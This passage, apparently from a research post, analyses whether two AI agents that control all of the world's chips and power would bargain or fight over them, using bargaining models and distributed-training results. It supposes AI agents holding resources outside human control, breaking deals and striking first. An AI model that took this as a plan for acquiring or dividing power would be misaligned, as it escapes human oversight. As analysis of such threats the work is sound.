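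A seller could keep some hardware as security. With k at 1.5, an 80/20 split produces 80.5 in total, of which the smaller holder produces 9. If the larger holder pays it another 31, both do very slightly better than the 40 each expects from fighting. A 70/30 split produces only 75, so no payment can give both agents 40. In this example, side payments can make both agents prefer a physical split to fighting only if one keeps about 80% or more of the hardware, and the other then depends on payments for most of its income.

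### One successor for both

The agents could also build a single system to run all the hardware for both of them, as the AIs do in the two stories described earlier. They would then have to agree on what the system should do, but not on how to divide the machines.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, analyses two parties that build one machine to act for them. He shows that if the parties have different beliefs about the world, it is generally inefficient for the machine to maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, with weights set by bargaining. Both parties would expect to do better under another policy that they could agree on.

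*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) extends this work. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Half of the cake is worth 20 to each of them, and all of it is worth 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will see a green one. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects a value of 27, more than the 20 from half.

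Alice and Bob have in effect made a bet. An efficient machine has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the machine has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, observing red changes these to 90 and 10 per cent. A second, independent observation like this would leave Bob with about 1 per cent. The weights stay fixed only if both parties always assign the same probabilities to what the machine observes.

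Desai and colleagues tested a simple version in a simulated grid world. The first party wanted the machine to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five went wrong. In a world where every move succeeded, the machine first headed for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. The second party's forecast of its own reward stayed high until the turn and then fell sharply. The researchers warn that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. An AI agent that still controlled some of the data centres could act on that temptation.

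The weights also aren't shares of output. If each agent's utility rises in proportion to the output spent on its goals, a machine that maximises the weighted sum of their utilities gives everything to the agent with the higher weighted utility per unit. An even division is equally good only if the agents are exactly tied. To reach other compromises, Critch lets the machine choose at random between policies before it starts, which makes the bargain a lottery again. The problem is smaller if each extra unit of output adds less utility than the last, because the weighted sum is then usually highest when both agents' goals get some of the output.

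Critch also assumes that both parties know exactly what policy the machine will follow and what the other believes. If they cannot agree on a policy, they fall back on separate, competing machines. If the machine is more capable than its designers, either party could find it hard to check or correct. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) raises a similar concern about bargains between humans and AI, where a commitment device has to bind a party that may later be able to outthink whatever enforces it.

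### Who holds the plant

All of these arrangements keep the hardware together, so somebody has to have custody of it. If A controls the plant and B is entitled to half of the output, A may use that control to become stronger and then stop handing over B's share. B can foresee this and may prefer to fight before it happens.

Powell gives a condition for when such a shift in power makes agreement impossible. Let W be the value of all output, now and in the future, and let δ be the discount factor. Let M_A and M_B be what the agents could expect from fighting. If A is about to grow stronger, peaceful bargaining must fail when

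δM_A(next year) − M_A(now) > W − [M_A(now) + M_B(now)].

The left-hand side is how much A's prospects from fighting improve. The right-hand side is what the two save by not fighting.

With a yearly output of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, W is 10. If a fight at even odds destroys 20 per cent of this, it is worth 4 to each agent, and a settlement saves 2. The deal therefore fails if 0.9 × M_A(next year) is greater than 6, which requires M_A(next year) to be above about 6.67. Since a certain victory would be worth 8, the deal fails only if custody raises A's odds of winning above about 83 per cent.

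Suppose custody would raise A's odds of winning to 90 per cent. Fighting would then be worth 7.2 to A next year, so A could not credibly promise B more than the remaining 2.8. Even if A also gave B all of this year's output, B would have 1 + 0.9 × 2.8, or 3.52, which is less than the 4 it expects from fighting now. If custody raised A's odds only to 80 per cent, B could get up to 4.24, and a deal would be possible.

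The limit depends on how destructive a fight would be and how soon custody changes the odds. If A could secure its advantage within a month, B could collect at most a month's output before then. A yearly discount factor of 0.9 is about 0.99 a month, so the right-hand column below roughly describes this case.

| Share of value lost in a fight | Highest odds for A at which a deal can hold, δ = 0.9 | Highest odds for A at which a deal can hold, δ = 0.99 |
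|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61% | 56% |
| 10% | 68% | 62% |
| 20% | 83% | 76% |
| 30% | no limit | 94% |

The scale exponent does not appear in these figures because the asset stays whole. It matters only if the agents reject joint operation and physically divide the asset instead.

In a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell questions whether shifts this large are realistic, partly because a party losing ground can spend more on arms. That option helps less when the other side holds the chips and electricity needed to rearm. Powell also notes that access to capital markets or help from outsiders can make a deal easier, but agents that together control everything have neither. In a model by Kennard and colleagues that caps payments, the parties can use them to offset a moderate shift in power. If the shift is larger, they accept a wasteful bargain,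 and beyond a certain size they always fight.

Handing over custody gradually can help. Fearon showed in a later model that rivals can bargain peacefully over territory that affects their military strength, provided that small concessions change each side's chance of winning only slightly. Powell found that if war destroys a fixed share d of the value, only a sudden jump of at least d/(1 − d) in one side's chance of winning makes fighting certain between very patient rivals. If war destroys 20 per cent of the value, that threshold is 25 percentage points. Agents could stay below it by transferring many small sites one at a time, but transferring a single vital plant might change the chance of winning all at once.

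Gradual transfers may also leave one side with nothing. Baliga and Sjöström analyse a version of Fearon's model in which one side makes all the offers and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the resource. The side making the offers demands another c(1 − δ)² of the resource each period, where c is its rival's cost of fighting. If δ is 0.9 and c equals one year's total output, that side gains 1 per cent of the resource a year. A rival that started with half would have nothing after 50 years and would never have had a reason to fight.

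### Joint operation with split custody

The agents could try to avoid the custody problem by each guarding half of the sites and linking the halves to work as one system. Each would then get 50. If one agent disconnected its half, each would get 35, so neither would gain just by leaving. Because neither would take over the other's sites, the agreement need not change the odds of winning a fight.

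An agent could still gain from a surprise attack. Suppose that attacking first raises an agent's chance of winning by f and being attacked first lowers it by the same amount. Powell's condition for war is then 2f(1 − d) > d. With 20 per cent damage, f must exceed 12.5 percentage points, which means the attacker's chance of winning must exceed 62.5 per cent, the same limit as for a physical split with constant returns. Joint operation therefore keeps the margin of safety that a physical split loses as k rises.

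The agents could instead divide custody by type of hardware, with one holding the fabs and the other the power stations. Each could then stop the other's production without attacking. That protection would weaken if one side stockpiled what the other supplies or learned to do without it. In Mohseni's model, an AI that does not care about humans leaves them better off only while it depends on what they supply or they can penalize it heavily enough. A supplier also loses its bargaining power if the AI can get the same input elsewhere. The same would apply between AI agents, so an agent with half of the world's power stations might have little leverage if a third agent controlled the rest.

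Splitting custody by site avoids this dependence on a particular input, but separated sites may work less well together than a single cluster. If each agent has an even chance of winning a fight that would destroy 20 per cent of the value, joint operation with equal shares is still better than fighting as long as separation reduces the value by less than 20 per cent. If striking first would give either agent a 55 per cent chance of winning, an attack is worth 44 per cent of the original value to the attacker, and separation can reduce the value by no more than 12 per cent.

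## Training experiments: what is lost when a run is spread out or halved

Agents that each guard half of the sites could still use all of them for one training run. That would be better than fighting only if the loss from separation were less than the 12 or 20 per cent worked out above. Researchers have trained enough models across distant sites to estimate that loss roughly. If the agents refused to train together, each would have to train its own model on half of the chips. The loss from doing so has to be estimated separately, because a run that works well across two sites shows how little the distance matters, but not how good a model either site could have trained alone.

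### Why the chips have to communicate

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. At each training step, the chips process a batch of text and compute the gradient, which shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce the loss.

The simplest way to use many chips is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same update to every copy before the next step. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, explains that the copies would drift apart without this exchange.

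The gradient is about as large as the model, and a big run can take more than a million steps, so the groups need very fast links. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated training a 405-billion-parameter model across data centres. With data parallelism, the sites needed a link of about 127 gigabits per second to spend even half their time computing instead of waiting.

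DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, reduces this traffic. Each site takes a number of ordinary training steps by itself, the inner steps. The sites then compare their models with the shared model they all started from, and take one outer step together:

new shared model = old shared model − η × average of (old shared model − site's model)

Here η sets the size of the outer step. If η is 1, the new shared model is the average of the sites' models. In practice, the outer step also has momentum, so it continues partly in the direction of earlier outer steps. Every site then restarts from the new shared model. With 100 inner steps to each outer step, the simulated 405-billion-parameter model needed 2 gigabits per second of bandwidth instead of 127.

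However, the sites' models diverge between outer steps, so the result differs from what one cluster would have produced and may be worse.

### Two sites, four or eight

Charles and colleagues measured how much worse a model performs when its training run is spread out. They trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, with 30 inner steps to each outer step, and gave every model of a given size the same amount of text. The table shows the loss for their two largest models.

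| Parameters | Data parallelism | DiLoCo, one site | DiLoCo, two sites | DiLoCo, four sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 |

Two sites did slightly better than ordinary data parallelism, but the gain came from the outer step, which also helps when there is only one site. The effect of splitting the run is therefore the difference between one site and two, which is 0.001 for the smaller model and zero for the larger. Four sites did about half a per cent worse than one.

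Runs on eight sites did worse, but the gap narrowed as models grew. Their loss was 3.9 per cent higher than with data parallelism at 35 million parameters and 1.1 per cent higher at 2.4 billion. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from these results that a run on eight sites needs about 1.5 times as much computing as a run on one to get the same model. If each doubling of the number of sites raised the computing needed by the same proportion, two sites would need 14 per cent more than one, but the runs in the table suggest a much smaller penalty.

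Two smaller experiments had worse results. In one, *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) trained a model of about 550 million parameters with eight workers. After fine-tuning, it scored 25 per cent on the multiple-choice test MMLU, the same as guessing, while the conventionally trained model scored 33 per cent. Switching back to data parallelism for the later stages of training did not repair the damage. However, the loss in the first stage was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than with data parallelism, while Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 for eight sites and a model of the same size. Something other than the split, such as the choice of settings, may therefore explain much of the difference.

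In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 600 million parameters on three supercomputers in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States, up to 7,400 km apart. Its loss was about 6 per cent higher than that of a model trained at one site. A run on two of the machines took nearly 20 hours, while the single-site run took under 6. Each exchange between sites took about 110 seconds regardless of the number of inner steps before it, so exchanges took up 32 per cent of the time when they happened every 100 inner steps and 3 per cent when they happened every 2,000.

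This team gave the spread and single-site runs the same batch size and number of steps, although Charles and colleagues had found that DiLoCo works best with larger batches. Raising the learning rate also improved the single-site model by more than half the gap, so the settings were far from the best. The experiment suggests how much worse a model might be if mismatched machines were linked in a hurry. The larger, better-tuned models are a closer guide to what capable agents could achieve, though even 10 billion parameters is small by commercial standards.

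### Decoupled DiLoCo

In the original DiLoCo, every site waits for the slowest one before each outer step. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, presents a method that removes this wait. It divides a cluster into "learners", each with its own chips, its own share of the data and a full copy of the model. A central "syncer", which runs on ordinary processors, maintains the shared model.

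The team cut the model into 24 fragments and synchronised one fragment at each step. The learners carry on training while a fragment is in transit. The syncer waits for a minimum number of learners to report, usually one in these experiments. It then gives the others a short grace period if network timing allows. It merges the versions, giving more weight to those from learners that have processed more text. If a learner fails, the rest continue without it. A learner that returns after a long absence copies the current model from a healthy one.

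Several of these features would suit two agents that don't trust each other. Each would always have a complete and nearly current copy of the model, so if one left, the other could continue with its own half of the chips. The system can also record the order of events in a run and replay it exactly, which might let an agent check parts of a joint run afterwards. But one company owned all the learners in these experiments, and the agents would still have to decide who would control the syncer.

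The design is mainly meant to cope with hardware failures. The team simulated clusters in which each chip is interrupted once a year on average, so with 1.2 million chips there is an interruption roughly every 26 seconds. An "elastic" data-parallel group can drop the affected chips and continue, but the whole group has to pause while it reorganises. The next table gives the simulated goodput, the share of a cluster's allotted time spent on useful training steps.

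| Chips | One elastic group | Two learners | Eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 94% | 98% |
| 300,000 | 80% | 88% | 96% |
| 600,000 | 69% | 80% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 70% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 54% | 80% |

Google's announcement of *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares the 88 per cent for eight learners with 27 per cent for data parallelism. The 27 per cent figure matches the simulation of a group that can't continue with fewer chips. Compared with the elastic group, which can, the advantage is smaller, at 88 per cent to 58 per cent.

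These figures show a diseconomy of scale. One elastic group of 1.2 million chips does as much useful work as 696,000 chips that never stop. A group twice as large does the work of 960,000, only 38 per cent more, so k is about 0.46. More chips mean more frequent failures, and each failure interrupts more chips. Two separate groups of 1.2 million would do 45 per cent more useful work than one group of 2.4 million.

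Failures are a reason to link chips loosely, but not a reason to have two owners. A single owner could divide the 2.4 million chips into two learners and recover most of the difference, or into eight and do better still.

The goodput figures come entirely from simulation, with a failure rate the team chose to be severe. For the benchmark scores, the team trained real models on thousands of chips, not millions, and simulated failures removed part of the hardware during some runs. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens without failures, averaged 70.1 per cent on text benchmarks with data parallelism and 69.8 with eight learners. With failures at the rate for 1.2 million chips, it averaged 69.7 with data parallelism and 69.8 with eight learners. Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained with separate learners also matched those trained with data parallelism.

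The team tested two learners, the closest case to two agents, on a model with 2 billion parameters. The model averaged 55.1 per cent on text, the same as with data parallelism, and 36.8 per cent on images, compared with 38.2 per cent with data parallelism. Fine-tuning did not cause the collapse that Acker and colleagues saw. After fine-tuning, the 5-billion-parameter model trained with eight learners did somewhat worse than the data-parallel one on a test of knowledge, but better on school mathematics.

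The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Each step took about as long as when all the learners were in one data centre, whereas data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower. The team concedes that this comparison is somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

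### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

DiLoCo works over slow links by changing the training algorithm. Agents that controlled the world's hardware could instead build fast links and keep ordinary data parallelism. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works out what this would take for a 10-gigawatt cluster spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States, chosen for their spare power.

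The imagined run lasts 100 days and uses 5 × 10^28 arithmetic operations, about 100 times as many as the training of xAI's Grok 4. It trains a model of 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens, in batches of 1.1 billion. This takes about 1.8 million steps of just under 5 seconds each. Signals take about 24 milliseconds to travel round the 4,800 km fibre network. With links of 6 million gigabits per second, the sites could exchange their gradients in about 220 milliseconds. Even stopping all computing during each exchange would add at most 5 days to the run.

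Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for fibre and $120 million for switches. The data centres would cost about $90 billion to build and the server racks another $150 billion, so the network would add less than 0.2 per cent to the total.

If a training run takes five extra days for every 100, the amount of training per day falls by just under 5 per cent. That is well within the limits of 12 and 20 per cent for agents that each guard half of the sites. The estimate doesn't assume that the agents accept a worse model, because the sites do the same calculation that a single cluster would.

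The design has not been built, and it depends on very large batches. Epoch AI extrapolated the batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from experiments with smaller models, whereas DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used batches of at most 63 million. With batches that small, the run would need about 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each, and an exchange of 220 milliseconds at each step would add about 80 per cent to the training time. Faster links could shorten the exchange to little more than the signal's travel time, cutting the delay to around 10 per cent.

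Companies have tried parts of this approach. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power. A long network can fail in more places and is harder to manage, and a future training method might need more communication than it could carry. But much of a modern run consists of generating text for the model to learn from, including its attempts at problems in reinforcement learning. This needs less communication than the pure text prediction in Epoch AI's example.

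The ordinary internet works much less well. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, and Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over such connections with plain data parallelism would take 5,000 years. DiLoCo and compression make internet training possible, but as of December 2025 the largest such runs had used about a thousandth as much computing as leading models. Epoch AI thinks the main obstacle is now gathering enough chips, not connecting them. Two agents with all the world's chips wouldn't face that shortage, but if they cut the dedicated links between their sites, they would have to rely on these slower methods.

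### Limits set by moving data

Communication also limits how large a run can be inside one data centre. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that a three-month run can't use current chips efficiently beyond about 2 × 10^28 operations, because the chips then spend more time moving data than calculating. Above about 2 × 10^31 operations, a three-month run is impossible with any number of chips.

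The upper limit, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall, comes from the delay each time chips pass results to one another. A model with N parameters needs about 20N tokens of text, so with B tokens in a batch it takes 20N/B steps. If the model has n layers and each exchange takes at least τ seconds, a step can't take less than 4nτ seconds. All the steps have to fit into the training time t, so

N ≤ tB / (80nτ).

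With three months, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, N can't exceed about 400 trillion.

Both limits depend on batch size. If batches can grow with the amount of text as fast as one 2024 study found, efficiency starts to fall at about 3 × 10^30 operations instead of 2 × 10^28. The 10-gigawatt design is above the lower limit, so it relies on large batches. The estimates also assume that every chip works from the same version of the model at each step, a requirement that DiLoCo relaxes.

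For a run beyond the efficient range, half of the chips would do more than half of the training, so an agent that lost half of its hardware would lose less than half of its training capacity. For a run below that range, half of the chips provide half of the training computation.

### What halving the compute does to loss

If the agents train separately, the question is how much worse a model becomes with half of the computing. Scaling laws give part of the answer. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict loss from the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. The best known comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022:

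L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (B here is a constant, not a batch size). E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing C has to trade model size against text. With the best choice, the reducible loss is proportional to

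C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

*Predict before you train* (2026) reports that the 2022 study put α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. With these values the exponent is about −0.154, so halving compute multiplies reducible loss by 2^0.154, an increase of about 11 per cent.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that the formula fits the data worse than standard machine-learning methods do and has no theoretical basis. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, offer a theoretical basis for a similar formula. They argue that both exponents should be one third because of how language models work, regardless of the particular text. Reducible loss then falls as the one-sixth power of computing, which agrees well with data from the Chinchilla models and the separate Farseer family. On this fit, halving the computing raises reducible loss by 12 per cent, close to the original formula's result.

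The rise in total loss is smaller, because the irreducible part stays the same. Charles and colleagues' data-parallel model with 10 billion parameters used 6.25 times as much computing as their model with 4 billion, and its loss was 2.090 instead of 2.224. This works out at a rise of about 2.4 per cent, or 0.05, each time computing is halved. Spreading the run over two sites raised the loss by 0.001 at most. For models of this size, training separately on half of the chips would therefore raise the loss far more than using all of them to train one model across two sites.

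### From loss to ability

Loss is not a measure of value, so a rise of only 2 or even 12 per cent does not prove that little value is lost. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same gap in computing can look negligible or large depending on what is measured. In the paper's simple model, a task consists of many tokens that all have to be right, and the error rate on the task is roughly proportional to reducible loss. Halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much computing. By the same reasoning, halving the computing raises an error rate of 10 per cent only to about 11, so the success rate falls from 90 to about 89 per cent.

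Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with a ceiling, such as a success rate, the gap between two developers eventually shrinks to zero, even if one developer's computing power grows exponentially faster than the other's. The gap can persist or grow on a measure without a ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete.

The length of task a model can complete depends on how reliable it is at each step. If a model gets 99 per cent of steps right and can't correct its mistakes, it has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. If its error rate rises by 12 per cent, from 1 to 1.12 per cent per step, it has an even chance of completing only about 61. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that once a model is reliable enough, small gains in accuracy per step greatly extend the tasks it can finish. The paper adds that real models don't have constant accuracy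 and may correct themselves, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

Measurements suggest a larger effect. The evaluation group METR rates AI agents by their time horizon, which is how long people need for the software tasks that an agent completes half of the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that the time horizon rises as the 0.454 power of training compute when training methods stay the same, so halving the compute would shorten it by 27 per cent. The evidence is thin because it comes from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. The effect may also weaken at larger scales.

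Dividing the chips could also slow the discovery of better methods. In a version of the model by Whitfill and colleagues, progress in algorithms depends on research labour and the computing available for experiments. AI researchers run on chips, so halving the hardware would halve both. With the returns to research that the paper cites for OpenAI, an agent working alone would eventually have algorithms 52 per cent as efficient as if the chips had not been divided. The less efficient algorithms and the smaller training run together shorten the time horizon by 46 per cent. Agents that shared their discoveries would avoid the loss from slower research, because they could all use the same algorithms.

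Half the chips can run only half as many copies of a model. If the value of the hardware is the number of copies multiplied by some measure of what each copy can do, the estimated effects imply the following rough values of k.

| Measure of each copy's worth | Fall when computing halves | k | Partition loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, starting from 90% | 1% | 1.02 | 1% |
| Time horizon, algorithms shared | 27% | 1.45 | 27% |
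| Time horizon, separate research | 46% | 1.89 | 46% |

If agents are equally strong and a fight would destroy 20 per cent of the value, an even split is acceptable in the first case but not in the other two. The last figure is close to the k of 2 implied by Epoch AI's rough estimate of the trade-off between training and running a model. This is weak support, because there is no evidence that a copy that can handle tasks twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. For work that divides easily into short tasks, it may be worth hardly any more.

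### Evidence for thresholds

The averages above would understate what is lost if some abilities appeared only after a model had enough training. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews the dispute over whether this happens. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many sudden jumps come from the scoring. If a model gets credit only for a perfect answer, steady improvement can look like no progress followed by sudden success. Du and colleagues replied that, even with smoother scoring, models perform no better than chance on certain tasks until their training loss falls below a particular level.

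*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) gives an example from Pythia, a family of models whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. On a test of working out the order of several objects, the version with 2.8 billion parameters scored zero through the first 10,000 training steps, 24 per cent at 50,000 steps and 50 per cent at 143,000. A version with 410 million parameters peaked at 28 per cent and then fell to 4 per cent.

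If the larger model improved steadily between the last two measurements, stopping it halfway through training would have cut its score from 50 per cent to about 30. An agent with half of the computing would therefore have lost about two fifths of the ability on this task, much more than the scaling laws would suggest. But if the full run had ended at 20,000 steps, half of it might have produced no ability at all.

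It is hard to forecast which abilities would suffer. One study cited in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that as few as 39 per cent of tasks improve predictably with scale. Average scores are easier to predict. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between a measure of loss and benchmark scores across 31 models. Two agents could therefore forecast the average effect of a split fairly well and still misjudge its effect on the ability they cared about most.

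If an ability requires a threshold amount of computing, dividing the hardware would often delay the ability rather than rule it out. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used in leading training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. If each agent's half of the hardware grew that fast, it would reach any given amount of computing about five months later than the undivided whole would have. If the agents stopped building, each would need better algorithms or longer training runs to make up the difference.

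## Evidence from AI companies: what a smaller share of compute has been worth

AI companies already divide the world's chips among themselves, so their models give some idea of what can be achieved with only a share of the chips. The comparisons are rough because the companies differ in more than their hardware.

Even the largest developers each use only a small part of total AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 16 million Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip. OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of that total, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The rest went to recommender systems, image generators, smaller companies' language models and other uses.

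An agent with half of the world's chips at that time would have had the equivalent of 8 million H100s, more than four times as many as OpenAI had. It could have trained anything that OpenAI trained. It would have lost only what else an owner of all 16 million could have done, and no company has ever owned all of the world's chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which have somewhat different amounts of hardware, offer a closer comparison. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and Anthropic at 1.2 million, about 30% less. Yet Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models on an index of many benchmarks in November 2026. Anthropic may have closed much of the hardware gap by then, because its spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's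 threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Still, starting the year with less hardware was evidently not decisive.

### Final training runs and the experiments before them

Before the final training run that produces a released model, a company runs many experiments to find out which methods work. These experiments use most of its research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the proportions for three companies.

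| Company | Period of spending | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. To estimate the cost of their final training runs, Denain and Wu converted the number of operations each released model needed into chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They assumed that chips achieve 15 to 35 per cent of their top speed in ordinary training, and less in reinforcement learning. Because companies pay for research before they release its results, Denain and Wu compared each period's spending with the models released a quarter later.

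The estimates measure spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, without which its share would be about 12 per cent. Three companies are too few to show whether smaller developers generally spend a larger share on final runs.

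Suppose an owner has 100 units of research computing and uses 10 for the final run and 90 for experiments. An agent with 50 units can still do the same final run, but it has only 40 left for experiments, 56 per cent fewer than the owner uses. It could instead halve both, to 5 and 45, if it preferred a smaller model to weaker methods.

Companies also use their chips to run models for users. In 2025 this took about half of OpenAI's computing and research took the rest, so a final training run might take around 5 per cent of the total. An agent that needed more experiments could run fewer copies of its existing models, but it would get less work done in the meantime.

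Recent final training runs have been small compared with the hardware available. Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. At a quarter of their top speed, the 1.2 million H100s Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could do 10^26 operations in about four days. Half the world's chips could do the same in 14 hours. Vladimir Nesov suggests in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have taken more than 10^26 operations.

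A yearly average can also understate how many chips a run needs at once. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a news article from October 2025, reports an estimate that a run of 10^27 operations would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. That is about an eighth of the company's computing for a year. But a company with half as many chips would have had to stop all other work on them for three months or let the run take six.

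### Returns to research

If the loss falls mainly on research, its size depends on how much less an agent discovers with fewer experiments. Suppose the quality of each copy of a model is proportional to E^λ, where E is the compute used for experiments. A λ below 1 means research has diminishing returns. If λ is 0.5, cutting E from 90 to 40 reduces quality by a third.

The two agents can run as many copies together as a single owner could, but each copy is two thirds as good, so the partition loss is also a third. Hardware can therefore have increasing returns even when research has diminishing ones, because every copy benefits from each discovery. In this example the loss stays below 20 per cent only if λ is less than about 0.28.

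Sharing results would avoid most of the loss. If the agents exchanged every finding and never repeated each other's work, together they would have 80 units of useful experiments and lose only 6 per cent. They would have to agree in advance who runs which experiments, because two agents that start with the same knowledge will probably try many of the same ideas first, and they gain nothing by exchanging identical results.

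Some experiments also have a minimum size. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so a developer has to test it at close to full scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that this favours companies with more computing, and that some inventions, such as the transformer design behind current language models, save more computing as models grow. In the example, an agent with 40 units for experiments could not run a test that needs 50.

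Better methods can matter more than a better-trained starting model. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives figures for several OpenAI models. After pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902). But o3 had much more reinforcement learning, and it scored 149 on a combined measure of ability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either (0.876) but scored 137, below o3. An agent that kept its final training run at full size but found fewer such improvements could fall well behind.

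Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26 per cent of its AI research and development, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The company uses "leads" to mean that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

Whether a larger group of AI researchers is more productive depends partly on how well they work together. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models a team whose best size is 1.75/(1 − y) − 1, where y measures how well its members coordinate. When y is 0.75, the best size is six, and twelve workers with complementary skills produce 4 per cent more as two teams than as one. When y is 0.97, the best size is about 57, and once y reaches 1, a larger team is always more productive per member.

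Current AI agents coordinate poorly. Imas and colleagues cite evidence that adding agents brings only about half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. Poor coordination reduces the benefit of having one owner, but it doesn't make two owners better than one, because a single owner can also organise its agents into small teams.

Research by AI could also make an early loss grow. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks in 2026 and found that the company's models were improving around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the acceleration to AI. thezvi's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. *My picture of the present in AI* had earlier estimated that AI sped up engineering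 by 1.6 times but overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times, partly because research also needs compute for experiments.

If dividing the chips means that each agent gets better models later, its AI researchers also improve later, which delays the models after those.

### A delay of 4.6 months

The effect of having less compute can also be measured as a delay. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. An agent that can use only half as much computing for training reaches that level once algorithms have become twice as efficient. The delay is

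12 × log 2 / log 6 ≈ 4.6 months.

This makes the strong assumption that progress does not slow after the split. The sixfold figure reflects the work of many companies that learn from each other, while two agents that kept their discoveries secret would each have only their own. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, an agent that researches alone on half of the hardware ends up with algorithms 52 per cent as efficient. At the same rate of progress, it would need another 4.4 months to make up for that, or about nine months in total.

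The delay would keep growing if the rate of progress fell permanently. An agent whose progress was 10 per cent slower would fall another 1.2 months behind each year and be nearly 11 months behind after five years.

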